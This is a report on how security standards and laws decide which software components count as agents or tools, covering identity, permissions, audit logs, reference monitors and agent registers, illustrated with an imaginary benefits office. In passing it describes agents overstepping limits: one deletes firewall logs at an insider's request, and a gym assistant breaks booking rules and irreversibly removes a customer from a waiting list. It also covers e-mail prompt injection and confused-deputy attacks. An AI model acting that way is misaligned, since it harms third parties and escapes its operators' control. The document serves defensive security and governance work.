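# Where security and regulatory frameworks draw the line between tools and agents

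## What changes when a piece of software counts as an agent?

Security standards and laws treat some software components (separable pieces of a larger system) as agents and others as tools. An agent is treated as an actor in its own right, whereas a tool's actions count as the actions of whoever uses it. The distinction determines whose name goes in the log and whom to ask when a record is wrong. It has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, usually by calling other software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that now offer them.

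### A benefits office

An imaginary benefits office accepts applications by e-mail. Four components handle each message before staff need to look at it.

A spam filter scores every incoming message, quarantines those that look like junk and passes the rest to the applications inbox. An orchestrator, the component that decides which other component runs next and passes work between them, opens a case for each message in the inbox. For most steps in the case, it calls an AI agent, which reads the application, looks up earlier claims and reported income, and proposes changes to the case record, such as a new address or a different monthly income. Before any change takes effect, an LLM-based classifier, a large language model (LLM) used only to label inputs, labels the proposal "allow" or "refer to a person". If the label is "allow", the AI agent writes the change to the case database, and the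 next payment is based on the new figures. Otherwise, the orchestrator puts the case in a caseworker's queue.

Suppose an applicant writes that she has started a part-time job. The AI agent finds two people with her name, picks the wrong record and raises the income on it. The classifier returns "allow". At the end of the month, a claimant who never wrote to the office receives a smaller payment and calls to ask who changed the record. How well the office can answer depends on which of its components it decided, months earlier, to treat as actors. The label "AI agent" describes how the component works, and a framework may still treat it as a tool.

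### Identity, permissions and log entries

When a component counts as an agent, it can get its own identity and credentials, its own permissions, log entries under its own name, and a named person who answers for it. Many problems start when an organization provides some of these but neglects the others.

Most of the vocabulary comes from managing human users. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one entity and is never reassigned to another within the same context. The office's AI agent could have a string such as "case-agent-1" as its identifier. A credential ties the identifier to something the holder controls, such as a secret cryptographic key.

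With those in place, a change to a case record goes through a fixed sequence:

- Identification: the AI agent presents its name to the case database.
- Authentication: the AI agent proves that the name is its own. The database sends a random value, the AI agent signs it with its private key, and the database checks the signature against the matching public key. Someone who knows the name but lacks the key gets no further.
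- Authorisation: the database decides whether this identity may do what it asks. It might let case-agent-1 change the income field on cases that the orchestrator has assigned to it, and refuse everything else. (Security engineers call the requesting party the subject and the thing requested the object.)
- Audit: the system records what happened, and someone can examine the record later. A useful entry would show that case-agent-1 changed the income on a given case at 10:42, acting on a given e-mail, after the classifier returned "allow".

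When the claimant rings, that last entry lets the office trace the error to a mismatched name within minutes.

Basic questions remain about how to apply these ideas to software instead of people. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked the public what counts as strong authentication for an AI agent, whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, and how to establish "least privilege", the smallest set of permissions that will do the job, when nobody can fully predict which actions the job will require. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

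The quickest way to get the AI agent running is to give it a caseworker's login instead of an identity of its own. The database then authenticates the caseworker, applies the caseworker's permissions and logs the caseworker's name. This is impersonation, because the component acts with another party's credentials, and the log may name a member of staff who had no part in the action. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post, describes this kind of credential sharing as already common. It recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, and linking these to the user or system that operates the agent. With both the separate identity and the link, the log shows which component acted and for whom.

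Separate permissions allow the office to give the AI agent less access than a caseworker has, but they can also give the agent more access than the person instructing it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, includes a scenario about an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on a company's machines. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider has no right to delete the logs, because the system checks only the agent's permissions. An applicant could try something similar on the benefits office by writing instructions into an e-mail. A separate identity for the agent would make the resulting change easier to trace, but only tight permissions would prevent it.

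### Who answers for it

Software can hold a key, use permissions and fill a log, but it cannot answer for anything. The word "accountability" tends to hide this. Among the definitions that NIST has collected, one describes accountability as the property that lets an investigator trace actions uniquely to the entity that performed them. Another concerns an individual who has charge of equipment, keys or information and is answerable to the proper authority for their loss or misuse. The office's AI agent can meet the first definition, but only people and organisations can meet the second. In the second sense, accountability differs from identity because it is the arrangement by which a person or organisation answers for what a component did.

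Desai and Riedl give a reason for keeping the two apart. The law keeps human agents in check because those who overstep can lose earnings, owe damages or have to perform a contract themselves. A program has nothing at stake, so if the benefits office declared case-agent-1 responsible for the wrong payment, no one would be under any pressure to fix the name matching.

In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer about a discount that the airline then refused to give. Before a civil tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued, in substance, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and the tribunal rejected the argument. A separate identity for the chatbot would presumably not have changed the result, though it might have helped the airline find out which program produced the wrong answer.

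Someone has to decide who is accountable for an agent's actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly and to write legal accountability and ownership of risk into their policies. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, Singapore's framework for agentic AI advises organisations to tie each agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions.

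Someone has to answer for a tool too. If the spam filter quarantines a genuine application and the applicant misses a deadline, the office still owes an explanation, and the mail administrator is the obvious person to ask, whether or not the filter has an identity. The responsible person is easier to find for a tool than for an agent, because a user or administrator has usually set the tool to work on that particular task. Nobody was at the keyboard when the AI agent picked the wrong record, so unless the office named someone beforehand, its staff will have to work out who was in charge after the damage is done.

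Naming someone does not always produce real accountability. In one of the joint guidance's scenarios, several agents with narrow remits collaborate on approving payments or updating records, and the outcome is wrong. Fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to establish which component or design choice caused the error. The scenario is hypothetical, but the benefits office has the same structure, in which the AI agent made a proposal, the classifier allowed it, and the orchestrator passed the work along. Human approval is the usual remedy, but people who receive too many requests can start approving them without reading, which NIST compares to how people treat login prompts. A caseworker who faces hundreds of referrals a day will start clicking "approve" to keep the queue moving, and the log will record human decisions on cases the caseworker hardly considered.

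### What people mean by "agent"

Some disagreements about software agents are about what the word "agent" means. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, describes an agent as a person who performs services for another under an agreement and subject to the other's control or right of control. Desai and Riedl use a fuller definition, which requires both sides to consent. Software cannot consent, and they conclude that AI agents are tools.

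Web standards call a program that requests and displays pages for a person, typically a browser, a "user agent". Despite the name, a browser is a tool by the definition given above, since a website ordinarily treats what the browser sends as coming from the person using it.

In AI research, an agent is a system that acts towards goals. In the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a rational agent chooses the action it expects to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. The idea is broad, and Desai and Riedl cite a list of "artificial agents" that includes smart thermostats. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word's use in AI to a 1973 paper and quotes a 1999 textbook, according to which there was no agreed definition, only a general consensus that autonomy was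 central.

Companies have since come little closer to agreeing on what an agent is. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared leading firms' definitions and found that autonomy was the only feature they all required. The firms still differed over what autonomy covered. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey's wording suggests that a customer-service chatbot is a rudimentary agent.

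The legal and AI senses of "agent" are nearly opposite, because a legal agent acts under a principal's control, while AI researchers use the word for software that can act without it. Desai and Riedl can therefore call AI agents tools while NIST wants to treat them as "first-class entities", and both can be right about the same program. Desai and Riedl are asking whether software can stand in a legal relationship with its user, whereas NIST is asking whether it needs its own key. CMS's summary of the Singapore framework adds to the confusion by calling the human or department in charge of an agent its "supervising agent".

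People often use three criteria to decide which components are actors, and each is hard to apply to some kinds of software. Autonomy is the degree to which a component acts without a person approving or directing each step. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a component's behaviour is explained by an outcome it is selecting for. Delegated authority is power to act that a principal has granted and can limit or withdraw.

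A case from August 2026 involves all three. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant achieved what its user had requested, but it acted without asking, and the user had not explicitly approved the method. It could not undo the removal.

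### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the office treats its AI agent as a feature of the case software and does not list it in any register. The agent runs on a key that the supplier created during installation. The key has wide access and is stored in a configuration file. NIST points out that a static key like this does not prove who is using it, because any person or program that obtains it can call the service. No one reviews the key's permissions because they are not recorded in any list. If the office later replaces the software and forgets the key, the access remains, and NIST warns that other agents may find such orphaned credentials and use them to widen their own access. Under the joint guidance, the office would keep a trusted register, staff would periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and the system would refuse access to any agent or key missing from it.

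Registering an agent is only a first step. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and inherits all of that access. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action took place under a trusted identity. If the agent had also been missing from the register, investigators would first have had to discover that it existed.

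The opposite mistake would be for the office to register everything, including every spam rule, overnight script and call to the classifier. Every entry needs an owner and a check against what is running, and someone must renew and eventually revoke any key it has. According to the joint guidance, logs from AI agents are already so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract. That point is about logs, but it seems likely to hold for registers too. CSIS describes a related problem in testing, where using the same label for a simple script and a fully autonomous decision system makes it hard to set a standard test for either.

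The evidence for this second problem is more limited. Leaving an actor off the register can lead to a breach that someone has to investigate, whereas listing too many mostly leads to inattention, which leaves less evidence. But inattention can bring back the first problem. If the office switches off a component but its key still works, an entry that nobody reads protects the case database no better than a missing one.

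## How did computer security decide what counts as an actor before AI agents?

The benefits office faces a problem that operating system designers met around 1970, when many people began to share one computer. To decide which parts of the machine could access which others, the designers needed a test of what counts as an actor. They decided that a component is an actor if it makes requests, and security engineers still use that test.

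### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

The earliest protection mechanisms kept one user's malice or mistakes from harming another user. In *Protection*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1971) pointed out that the reasons for having them apply just as strongly to programs. A bug in one program should not damage other programs, and someone who buys a program may want to run it without trusting it. Lampson therefore assigned rights to "domains", a deliberately neutral word for any context with its own set of powers, such as a person's session at a terminal or a single running program. Security texts now use the word "subject" instead.

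In an access check, a rule allows or refuses a subject's request to perform an operation on an object. The check is worthless if a subject can give a false name, so in Lampson's design the system supplies the name. If program number 6389 sends another program the message "31, 45, 9", the recipient gets "6389, 31, 45, 9". The sender cannot change the first number, and someone who learns the number cannot use it to pose as the sender. This works as long as one operating system delivers every message. On a network no single system does, so programs there usually have to prove their names with cryptographic keys.

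Lampson set out the permissions in an access matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. A small one for the benefits office might look like this:

| Subject | Applications inbox | Case records | Audit log | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | deliver messages | – | – | – |
| Orchestrator | read | open a case | – | start, stop |
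| AI agent | read | read, change address and income | – | – |
| Classifier | – | – | – | – |
| Caseworker | read | read, change any field | read | stop |

The AI agent has both a row and a column in the access matrix. It is a subject when it changes a record and an object when a caseworker stops it. Lampson's domains were also objects, so whether a component counts as a subject depends on the request.

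The classifier's row is empty because it receives a proposal from the orchestrator and returns a label without requesting access to anything in the table. But the classifier is also an ordinary process on a server, and the server's operating system checks its requests to read files and use memory, as it does for any other process. The same component can therefore be a subject in one system and not in another.

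Lampson also described how the cells get filled in. A subject that owns an object can give other subjects permissions on it, and a subject can pass on a permission of its own only if that permission is marked as copyable. This rule keeps an untested program from giving away access that its creator never meant it to share. With suitable rights, the orchestrator could give the AI agent access to one case record when it opens the case and withdraw it afterwards. That would restrict the agent more than the table above does, but it would have prevented the wrong-record error only if something other than the agent had already matched the e-mail to a record.

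Most cells in a large matrix are empty, so real systems rarely store the whole matrix. Some attach an access control list to each object, naming the subjects that may use it. Others give each subject a set of unforgeable tickets, called capabilities, for the objects it may use.

The US Department of Defense (1985) included the distinction between subjects and objects in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, widely known as the Orange Book. Its glossary says that people, running programs and hardware can all be subjects if they are "active", meaning that they move information between objects or alter the state of the system. This doesn't require initiative, so a running program that only copies one file into another qualifies. Objects are passive and hold or receive information. Technically, the glossary defines a subject as a process (a program in execution) paired with a domain,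 meaning the set of objects the subject can access.

### The reference monitor

An access matrix protects a system only if some component checks it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked to plan research on this problem. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs to take control of the operating system from inside.

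The panel proposed the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach another program, a file or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the subject may do. The check must always run, because a program that can bypass it is not controlled, and it must be tamper-proof. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case.

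Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell system of the time. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system was also far too big to serve as the reference monitor itself, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including supporting software, and testers had already broken into it several times.

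The reference monitor does not fit neatly into the matrix. In the benefits office, it is the permission check inside the case database. It approves or denies requests from the AI agent and the caseworkers but does not request case records for itself. If it needed permission to do its work, another component would have to check that permission. Anderson's rule was that any program exempt from the checks is part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. Since 1972, then, security engineers have had a category for components that approve or deny other components' requests without being ordinary subjects.

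The classifier also decides whether to allow what the AI agent proposes, but it is not a reference monitor. The database checks the AI agent's permissions but not the classifier's label, so an AI agent that skipped the classifier could still write to the record. The office could prevent this by configuring the database to require a signed "allow" with each change. The classifier would still not qualify, because the office has no way to analyse a large language model completely.

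Control AC-25 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, still lists the three requirements almost word for word. According to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, the control is in none of NIST's baselines, the standard selections of controls for systems at different levels of risk. An organisation can therefore meet its baseline without showing that any component satisfies all three requirements.

### How programs got names of their own

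In the systems that Anderson studied, a program acted on a person's authority, and the aim was to limit it to what that person was allowed to do. In the Orange Book, likewise, a "user" is always a person, and a subject's security level can never exceed its user's clearance. The glossary also describes a danger in this arrangement, the Trojan horse, which is a useful program with hidden functions that exploit the permissions of whoever runs it. The access check treats what those functions do as the actions of a legitimate user.

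Control IA-2 in SP 800-53 still works this way. The current wording appears in *Identification and Authentication (IA)*, a page from FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. An organisation must uniquely identify and authenticate its users and "associate that unique identification with processes acting on behalf of those users". IA-8 has a similar rule for outside users. If a caseworker started an AI agent to summarise one file, IA-2 would require a link between the agent and the caseworker. The agent could still have the separate but linked identity that NIST now recommends, because the wording does not require it to log in as the caseworker.

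IA-2 is less useful when no particular person started the program. Case-agent-1 handles whatever arrives in the inbox, including at night when nobody is in the building. Control IA-9 covers programs of this kind by requiring an organisation to identify and authenticate services and applications "before establishing communications with devices, users, or other services or applications". NIST's explanation of the control, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 IA-9*, gives applications that query a database as one example, and case-agent-1 queries a database.

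In the previous revision of the catalogue, shown in CSF Tools' *IA-9*, the control covered only "information system services"; the current version adds applications. Both versions have a blank where the organisation specifies which services it means. NIST therefore lets each organisation decide which programs need names, and the control gives no test for choosing them.

Organizations can also easily leave the blank in IA-9 empty, because the control is in none of the three baselines that FedRAMP lists. IA-2 is in all three. A cloud provider that follows a baseline must therefore authenticate every member of staff, but IA-9 does not require it to authenticate its programs to one another. A narrower control, in two of the three baselines, bans unencrypted static credentials embedded in applications. That ban would cover a supplier's key left in a configuration file, but it would not give the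 program that used the key its own identity.

US health law mentions software more directly. The 2003 security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to organisations such as hospitals and health insurers, and to contractors that handle their data. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires them to restrict access to electronic health information to "those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". Under this wording, a backup script and an AI agent are both "software programs".

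The same section of the rule requires a unique name or number for tracking "user identity" and a procedure to verify that a "person or entity" seeking access is the one claimed. It does not spell out whether a program counts as a user or an entity. A hospital clearly has to decide what an AI agent may read, but it could not be sure from this section alone that the agent needs its own name or number.

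### Non-person entities and zero trust

US government documents use the term "non-person entity" for a non-human participant in a computer system, such as a device or a service account (an account that a program uses). The term matters most in zero-trust architecture, an approach to security in which a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the organisation's own network. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through security once and can then move freely around the departure area. An attacker who got inside an office network could often move around it just as freely.

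Rose and colleagues define subjects as "end users, applications and other non-human entities that request information from resources". They use "user" only for people and "subject" everywhere else, so "subject" includes software unless they state otherwise. In one passage they describe a subject as a combination of user, application and device. Under that description, a caseworker using the case software on an office laptop is a different subject from the same caseworker using it on a home computer, and the system may treat the two differently.

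Several components share the work of the reference monitor. A policy engine decides whether to grant access and logs the decision. A policy administrator then opens or closes the connection, and a policy enforcement point between the subject and the resource enforces the decision. The subject gets access for one session at a time, and access to one resource does not extend to others.

The policy engine can also take behaviour into account. If case-agent-1 normally changes about forty records a night and suddenly tries to change four thousand, the engine could refuse. The unusual pattern is useful mainly as a sign that someone has stolen the credentials or subverted the software, rather than as evidence of what the program is trying to do. The program is a subject however it behaves.

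In 2020, Rose and colleagues noted that organisations were using AI and other software agents to manage network security, and said that how these agents should authenticate themselves was an open issue. They worried that a program might be allowed to authenticate with weaker evidence than a person doing the same job, for example a single key where an administrator needs several proofs of identity. An attacker could steal the key and pose as the agent, or trick the agent into misusing its own access. Security engineers call the second attack the confused deputy problem.

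### Workload identity

Moving a static key from a configuration file to a secure vault makes it harder to steal, but the program then needs another key to open the vault. Workload identity is a way to avoid this problem. A workload is a running program, with or without AI, and its identity comes from facts about where and how it is running.

The best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A SPIFFE identity is a structured name with two parts. One is the trust domain, the organisation or environment that vouches for the name, and the other is a path that identifies the workload, such as "case-agent". With SPIRE, a widely used implementation of the standard, the benefits office would issue and check an identity roughly as follows:

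1. An administrator registers a rule, for instance that a program running under a certain account on the case servers is entitled to the name "case-agent".
2. Each case server proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. When the AI agent starts, it asks a helper program on the same machine for its identity. The AI agent presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and what account it runs under, and compares the answers with the registered rules.
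4. If they match, the AI agent receives a private key and a certificate, signed by the SPIRE server, that contains its name. The certificate typically expires within hours, and the helper renews it automatically.
5. When the AI agent connects to the case database, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The database checks the signature and the expiry date, reads the name and looks up the permissions. The AI agent checks the database's certificate in the same way.

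The third step is close to Lampson's message system. The operating system supplies the facts about the caller, much as Lampson's system put 6389 at the front of the message, and the certificate then makes the result usable on a network. (SPIRE's developers call the helper an "agent", which adds one more meaning to an overworked word.)

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, has a working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) that is extending this approach. The group is developing standards for workloads that have to identify themselves across clouds and organisations, including when one service calls another during a longer task.

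A certificate of this kind is good evidence of which program is calling and where it runs. For a conventional program, this information is very useful for predicting what the program will do. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on the text it has just read. If an applicant hides instructions in an e-mail and the AI agent follows them, the agent's certificate remains valid.

### Who chose the request, and why

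Official definitions of a subject have stayed very similar. NIST's glossary entry *subject* collects several. The one from SP 800-53 is nearly identical to the Orange Book's. Another, from NIST's guide to attribute-based access control, is "the entity requesting to perform an operation upon the object". The digital identity guidelines include software and services among possible subjects, but restrict the term to natural persons within the guidelines. None of these definitions mentions autonomy or goals.

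There is a good practical case for defining actors without reference to how they work inside. An administrator can see from the network traffic whether a program makes requests. An overnight script and an AI agent go through the same check, so the administrator can limit what the agent can reach without settling whether it "really" decides anything. Anderson thought it made no difference to the model whether a subject was a user or a program, and people have since applied the model to cloud services and AI agents without much change.

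In the case of the wrong record, the database received a request from case-agent-1 to change the income on a claimant's record. The agent's name was genuine and its permissions covered the operation. A reference monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements would have allowed the change, because it did not have to check whether the record belonged to the woman who had written to the office.

An investigator also could not learn from the access decision who chose that record, or why. The choice could have come from the applicant's e-mail, from the orchestrator when it assigned the case, or from the AI agent when it picked between two people with the same name. This gap is usually tolerable with an overnight script, because a programmer chose the requests in advance and an investigator can read the reasons in the code. The AI agent made its choice while it was running, based on a message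 from a stranger. To reconstruct that choice, the office would need a record of what the AI agent had read and which alternatives it had considered, but the access-control model does not require anyone to keep one.

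## How do current security standards define an AI agent?

The access-control test is whether a program makes requests, so it covers AI agents without distinguishing them from other programs. In 2026, several standards bodies and security agencies have tried to define AI agents more specifically. Their definitions draw on the same few elements: an AI model, access to other software, some freedom from supervision, and a goal. They differ on which of these an agent must have. Most of the definitions also create no duties for organizations that use agents, so the benefits office could classify its AI agent correctly and still not know what to do about it.

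### NIST's concept paper

The concept paper of February 2026 comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example security systems from commercial products. Booth and colleagues define "software and AI agents" together as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision" to achieve complex goals. The office's AI agent meets this definition. It is less clear what else does, because there is no measure for "limited" or "complex". An overnight script that recalculates ten thousand payments runs without supervision, but people could disagree about whether its goal is complex.

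The project would cover "agentic architectures", in which software takes in instructions, uses them to fetch more context from other resources, processes the results, possibly takes an action, and returns a response. It would exclude two common designs: an LLM working only from its training data, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers.

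This description doesn't clearly explain why RAG is excluded, since a RAG system also takes an instruction, fetches context based on it and returns a response. An appendix to the paper suggests a difference. In its example, the agent calls the model several times and may fetch more tools and resources for it each time, whereas a basic RAG system does one lookup that its programmers fixed in advance. If that is the test, which Booth and colleagues do not state explicitly, an assistant that answers caseworkers' questions after a single search of the benefit rules would be out of scope, but would come into scope once the model could request another search.

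They are also inconsistent about whether an agent must act. Their definition requires action, but their account of agentic architectures makes it optional, and their possible use cases include security software that only recommends what to do. This makes sense for identity management, because software that only recommends may still need to read data from many connected systems, each of which has to check whether it is authorized. If the office's AI agent only proposed changes and a caseworker typed them into the database, the agent would still need permission to look up earlier claims and reported income.

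*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between AI agents and other software agents as an open question and asks respondents to explain it. It also asks how agentic architectures differ from microservices, the common practice of building an application from many small programs that call one another. The web page announcing the paper defines AI agents more loosely, as software systems that "use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks". The spam filter and almost any scheduled script meet that definition.

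The project's first phase would also exclude some agents because of who runs them, regardless of how they work. It would cover agents that an enterprise runs itself and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. If an applicant's own AI assistant wrote to the benefits office, this phase would not help the office recognise it.

The paper imposes no obligations. NCCoE plans a practice guide with worked examples, and hopes to show, among other things, how to tie an agent to a particular user and how to track where an agent's prompts and data came from. Tracking these sources would provide some of the information that the access-control model leaves out, since an investigator could at least see which e-mail the agent had read before it changed the wrong record.

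NCCoE has since published a summary of the 600-odd responses on an online hub, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) Apart from that substitution, the definition on the project page is almost the same as the one in the concept paper. The themes that NIST identified in an August blog post about the comments, such as shared credentials and overly broad access, concern how to manage agents, not which programs count as agents.

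### NIST's request for information

A month before the concept paper, another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked the public about the security of AI agents. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding", the surrounding software that equips the model with tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The request covers systems whose actions cause lasting changes outside the system itself. It excludes chatbots, and RAG systems not set up to act autonomously.

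The office's AI agent meets CAISI's definition because it writes to the case database. The version that only proposes changes to a caseworker might not, although it would fit the use cases in NCCoE's concept paper. Two parts of the same institute, writing within a month of each other, may therefore classify the same program differently, probably because their purposes differ. CAISI was mainly interested in the damage an insecure agent could do, while NCCoE was mainly interested in which programs need authentication.

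*Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that agents differ from conventional AI applications in their capacity for autonomous action rather than in their underlying model. This has some merit, because the same LLM could power both the office's AI agent and its classifier. But if autonomous action were enough, the overnight script would be an agent too. CAISI's word "discretionary" reasonably excludes the script, since a programmer chose its actions in advance.

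NIST's request for information imposes no requirements, but several respondents wanted them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies including Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson called for agents to have unique, verifiable credentials, limited permissions, and a way to revoke them at machine speed. Ericsson described agents as "new insiders". Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but do not yet fully cover agents.

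Some of these companies sell identity or network security products, and SpruceID, which submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), builds digital identity infrastructure. Their agreement that every agent needs an identity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though it suggests that suppliers think they can provide one.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST's planned control overlays may have more influence because they build on the SP 800-53 catalogue, which federal agencies already have to apply. Each overlay adapts the catalogue's controls to a particular kind of system. Digital Health Insights reports that NIST proposed starting with five overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single-agent systems, multi-agent systems, and the practices of AI developers. The single-agent examples are workplace copilots and coding assistants that can act autonomously within a company's environment.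 In a multi-agent system, several agents coordinate to complete a complex workflow.

Predictive AI covers decision-making systems such as those for credit underwriting and résumé screening. NIST separates these systems from agents, even though they may affect a rejected applicant just as strongly. The office's classifier could fit either of two NIST overlays, neither of which is for agents. It contains an LLM, which suggests the generative overlay, but it sorts cases much as a résumé screener does, which suggests the predictive one.

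NIST circulated an outline for predictive AI in January 2026. In October it renamed the series *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but it does not appear to have published a draft for either kind of agent system. A finished agent overlay could fill the blank in control IA-9 with AI agents, so organisations would no longer have to decide for themselves whether their agents must authenticate.

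### The six agencies' guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, detailed guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners (six cyber agencies from five countries in all), defines agentic AI systems as consisting of one or more agents that "fundamentally rely on an AI model" to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Unlike traditional LLM systems, these systems accomplish objectives that are not fully specified, act autonomously, behave in goal-directed ways and make long-term plans. The agencies also list an agent's attributes, including measurable goals, access to tools, and permission to act on other systems. They contrast agentic AI with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content for people to use.

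An organisation could easily have trouble applying the reference to long-term plans. The office's AI agent may finish with an application in a few minutes, and the orchestrator sets the overall sequence of work. It would be odd if the guidance did not cover the agent for that reason. The agencies probably mean these features as typical of agentic systems, but they do not specify how many of them a system needs.

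The agencies' advice on identity is much more exact. Developers should build each agent as a "distinct principal", meaning an identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. (In law, a principal is the party an agent acts for.) Agents should authenticate themselves on every call to a service or another agent, and present fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call. They should also prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. No agent should be able to change its own privileges, and if an agent delegates work without approval, the delegation should at least have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

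The guidance is advisory. In it, the agencies recommend using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Changing the income figure that someone's next payment depends on seems to be neither, so the benefits office might have to switch off its AI agent if it followed the guidance strictly.

The definition also covers a whole system, including the LLM and its tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, while the duty to have a separate identity applies to each agent inside that system. The orchestrator, the AI agent and the classifier could reasonably form a single agentic system, but the office would still have to work out which of them are agents before it issued keys. The agencies note that some systems can create sub-agents for particular sub-tasks. If each sub-agent needs its own keys and an entry in the register, the office's list of agents could change several times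 during a single case.

### Two definitions from outside the agent boom

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, was published in 2022, before most companies were selling AI agents. It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". This is close to the textbook idea of an agent in AI research, and it doesn't require a language model, tools or delegation. An office's spam filter seems to qualify, because it senses incoming mail and moves some messages to quarantine. The filter might not qualify if keeping out junk is the office's goal rather than the filter's, but on that reading it is hard to see how any of the office's software could have goals of its own.

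The older idea of an agent is still in use. ANSI, which represents the United States in ISO, published an article about CAISI's request called *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The article describes agent systems as ones that perceive their environment, make decisions and act towards specific goals without constant human intervention. It leaves out the generative model and the scaffolding, so a reader who relied on it would have a broader idea of an agent than CAISI's.

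ISO's definition of autonomy, by contrast, is very demanding. A system is autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. The office's AI agent cannot decide to stop processing benefit claims and take up housing applications, so under ISO's definitions it is an AI agent but not autonomous. Under NIST's definitions and the six agencies' guidance, a program that is not autonomous would hardly be an agent. An organisation that took its definition of "agent" from one document and its definition of "autonomous" from another could therefore write a policy that applies to none of its software.

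As a vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 creates no security duties of its own, although other ISO standards on AI borrow its terms.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of security risks, treats agency as a matter of degree. In its 2025 list for LLM applications, an application has agency to the extent that its developer lets it call functions or connect to other systems in response to a prompt. The list's ten risks include "excessive agency", which OWASP traces to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Its separate list of risks for agentic applications includes hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools and abusing its identity and privileges.

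A developer can use the 2025 list without first deciding whether a component is an agent. The developer assesses how much the model can do and removes whatever it does not need. For the benefits office, this might mean taking away the AI agent's ability to change addresses if hardly any applicants move. The list is less useful for a register, where each component is either included or not. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling, but caution that its list for LLM applications concentrates on weaknesses in LLMs and may miss attacks specific to agents.

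### Identity protocols

Engineers who design identity protocols need to decide what information one program should present to another. They can do much of that work without a general definition of an agent.

An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on agent authentication from early 2026 defines an agent as a workload that interacts repeatedly with an LLM and a set of tools until the model or the agent's own logic ends the task. The agent may receive input from a user or act autonomously, so the definition doesn't require it to run unsupervised. The defining feature is the repeated interaction, as it seems to be in the appendix to NIST's concept paper. Because every agent is a workload under this definition, it can get an identity in the same way as any other running program, and little depends on whether it is called an agent.

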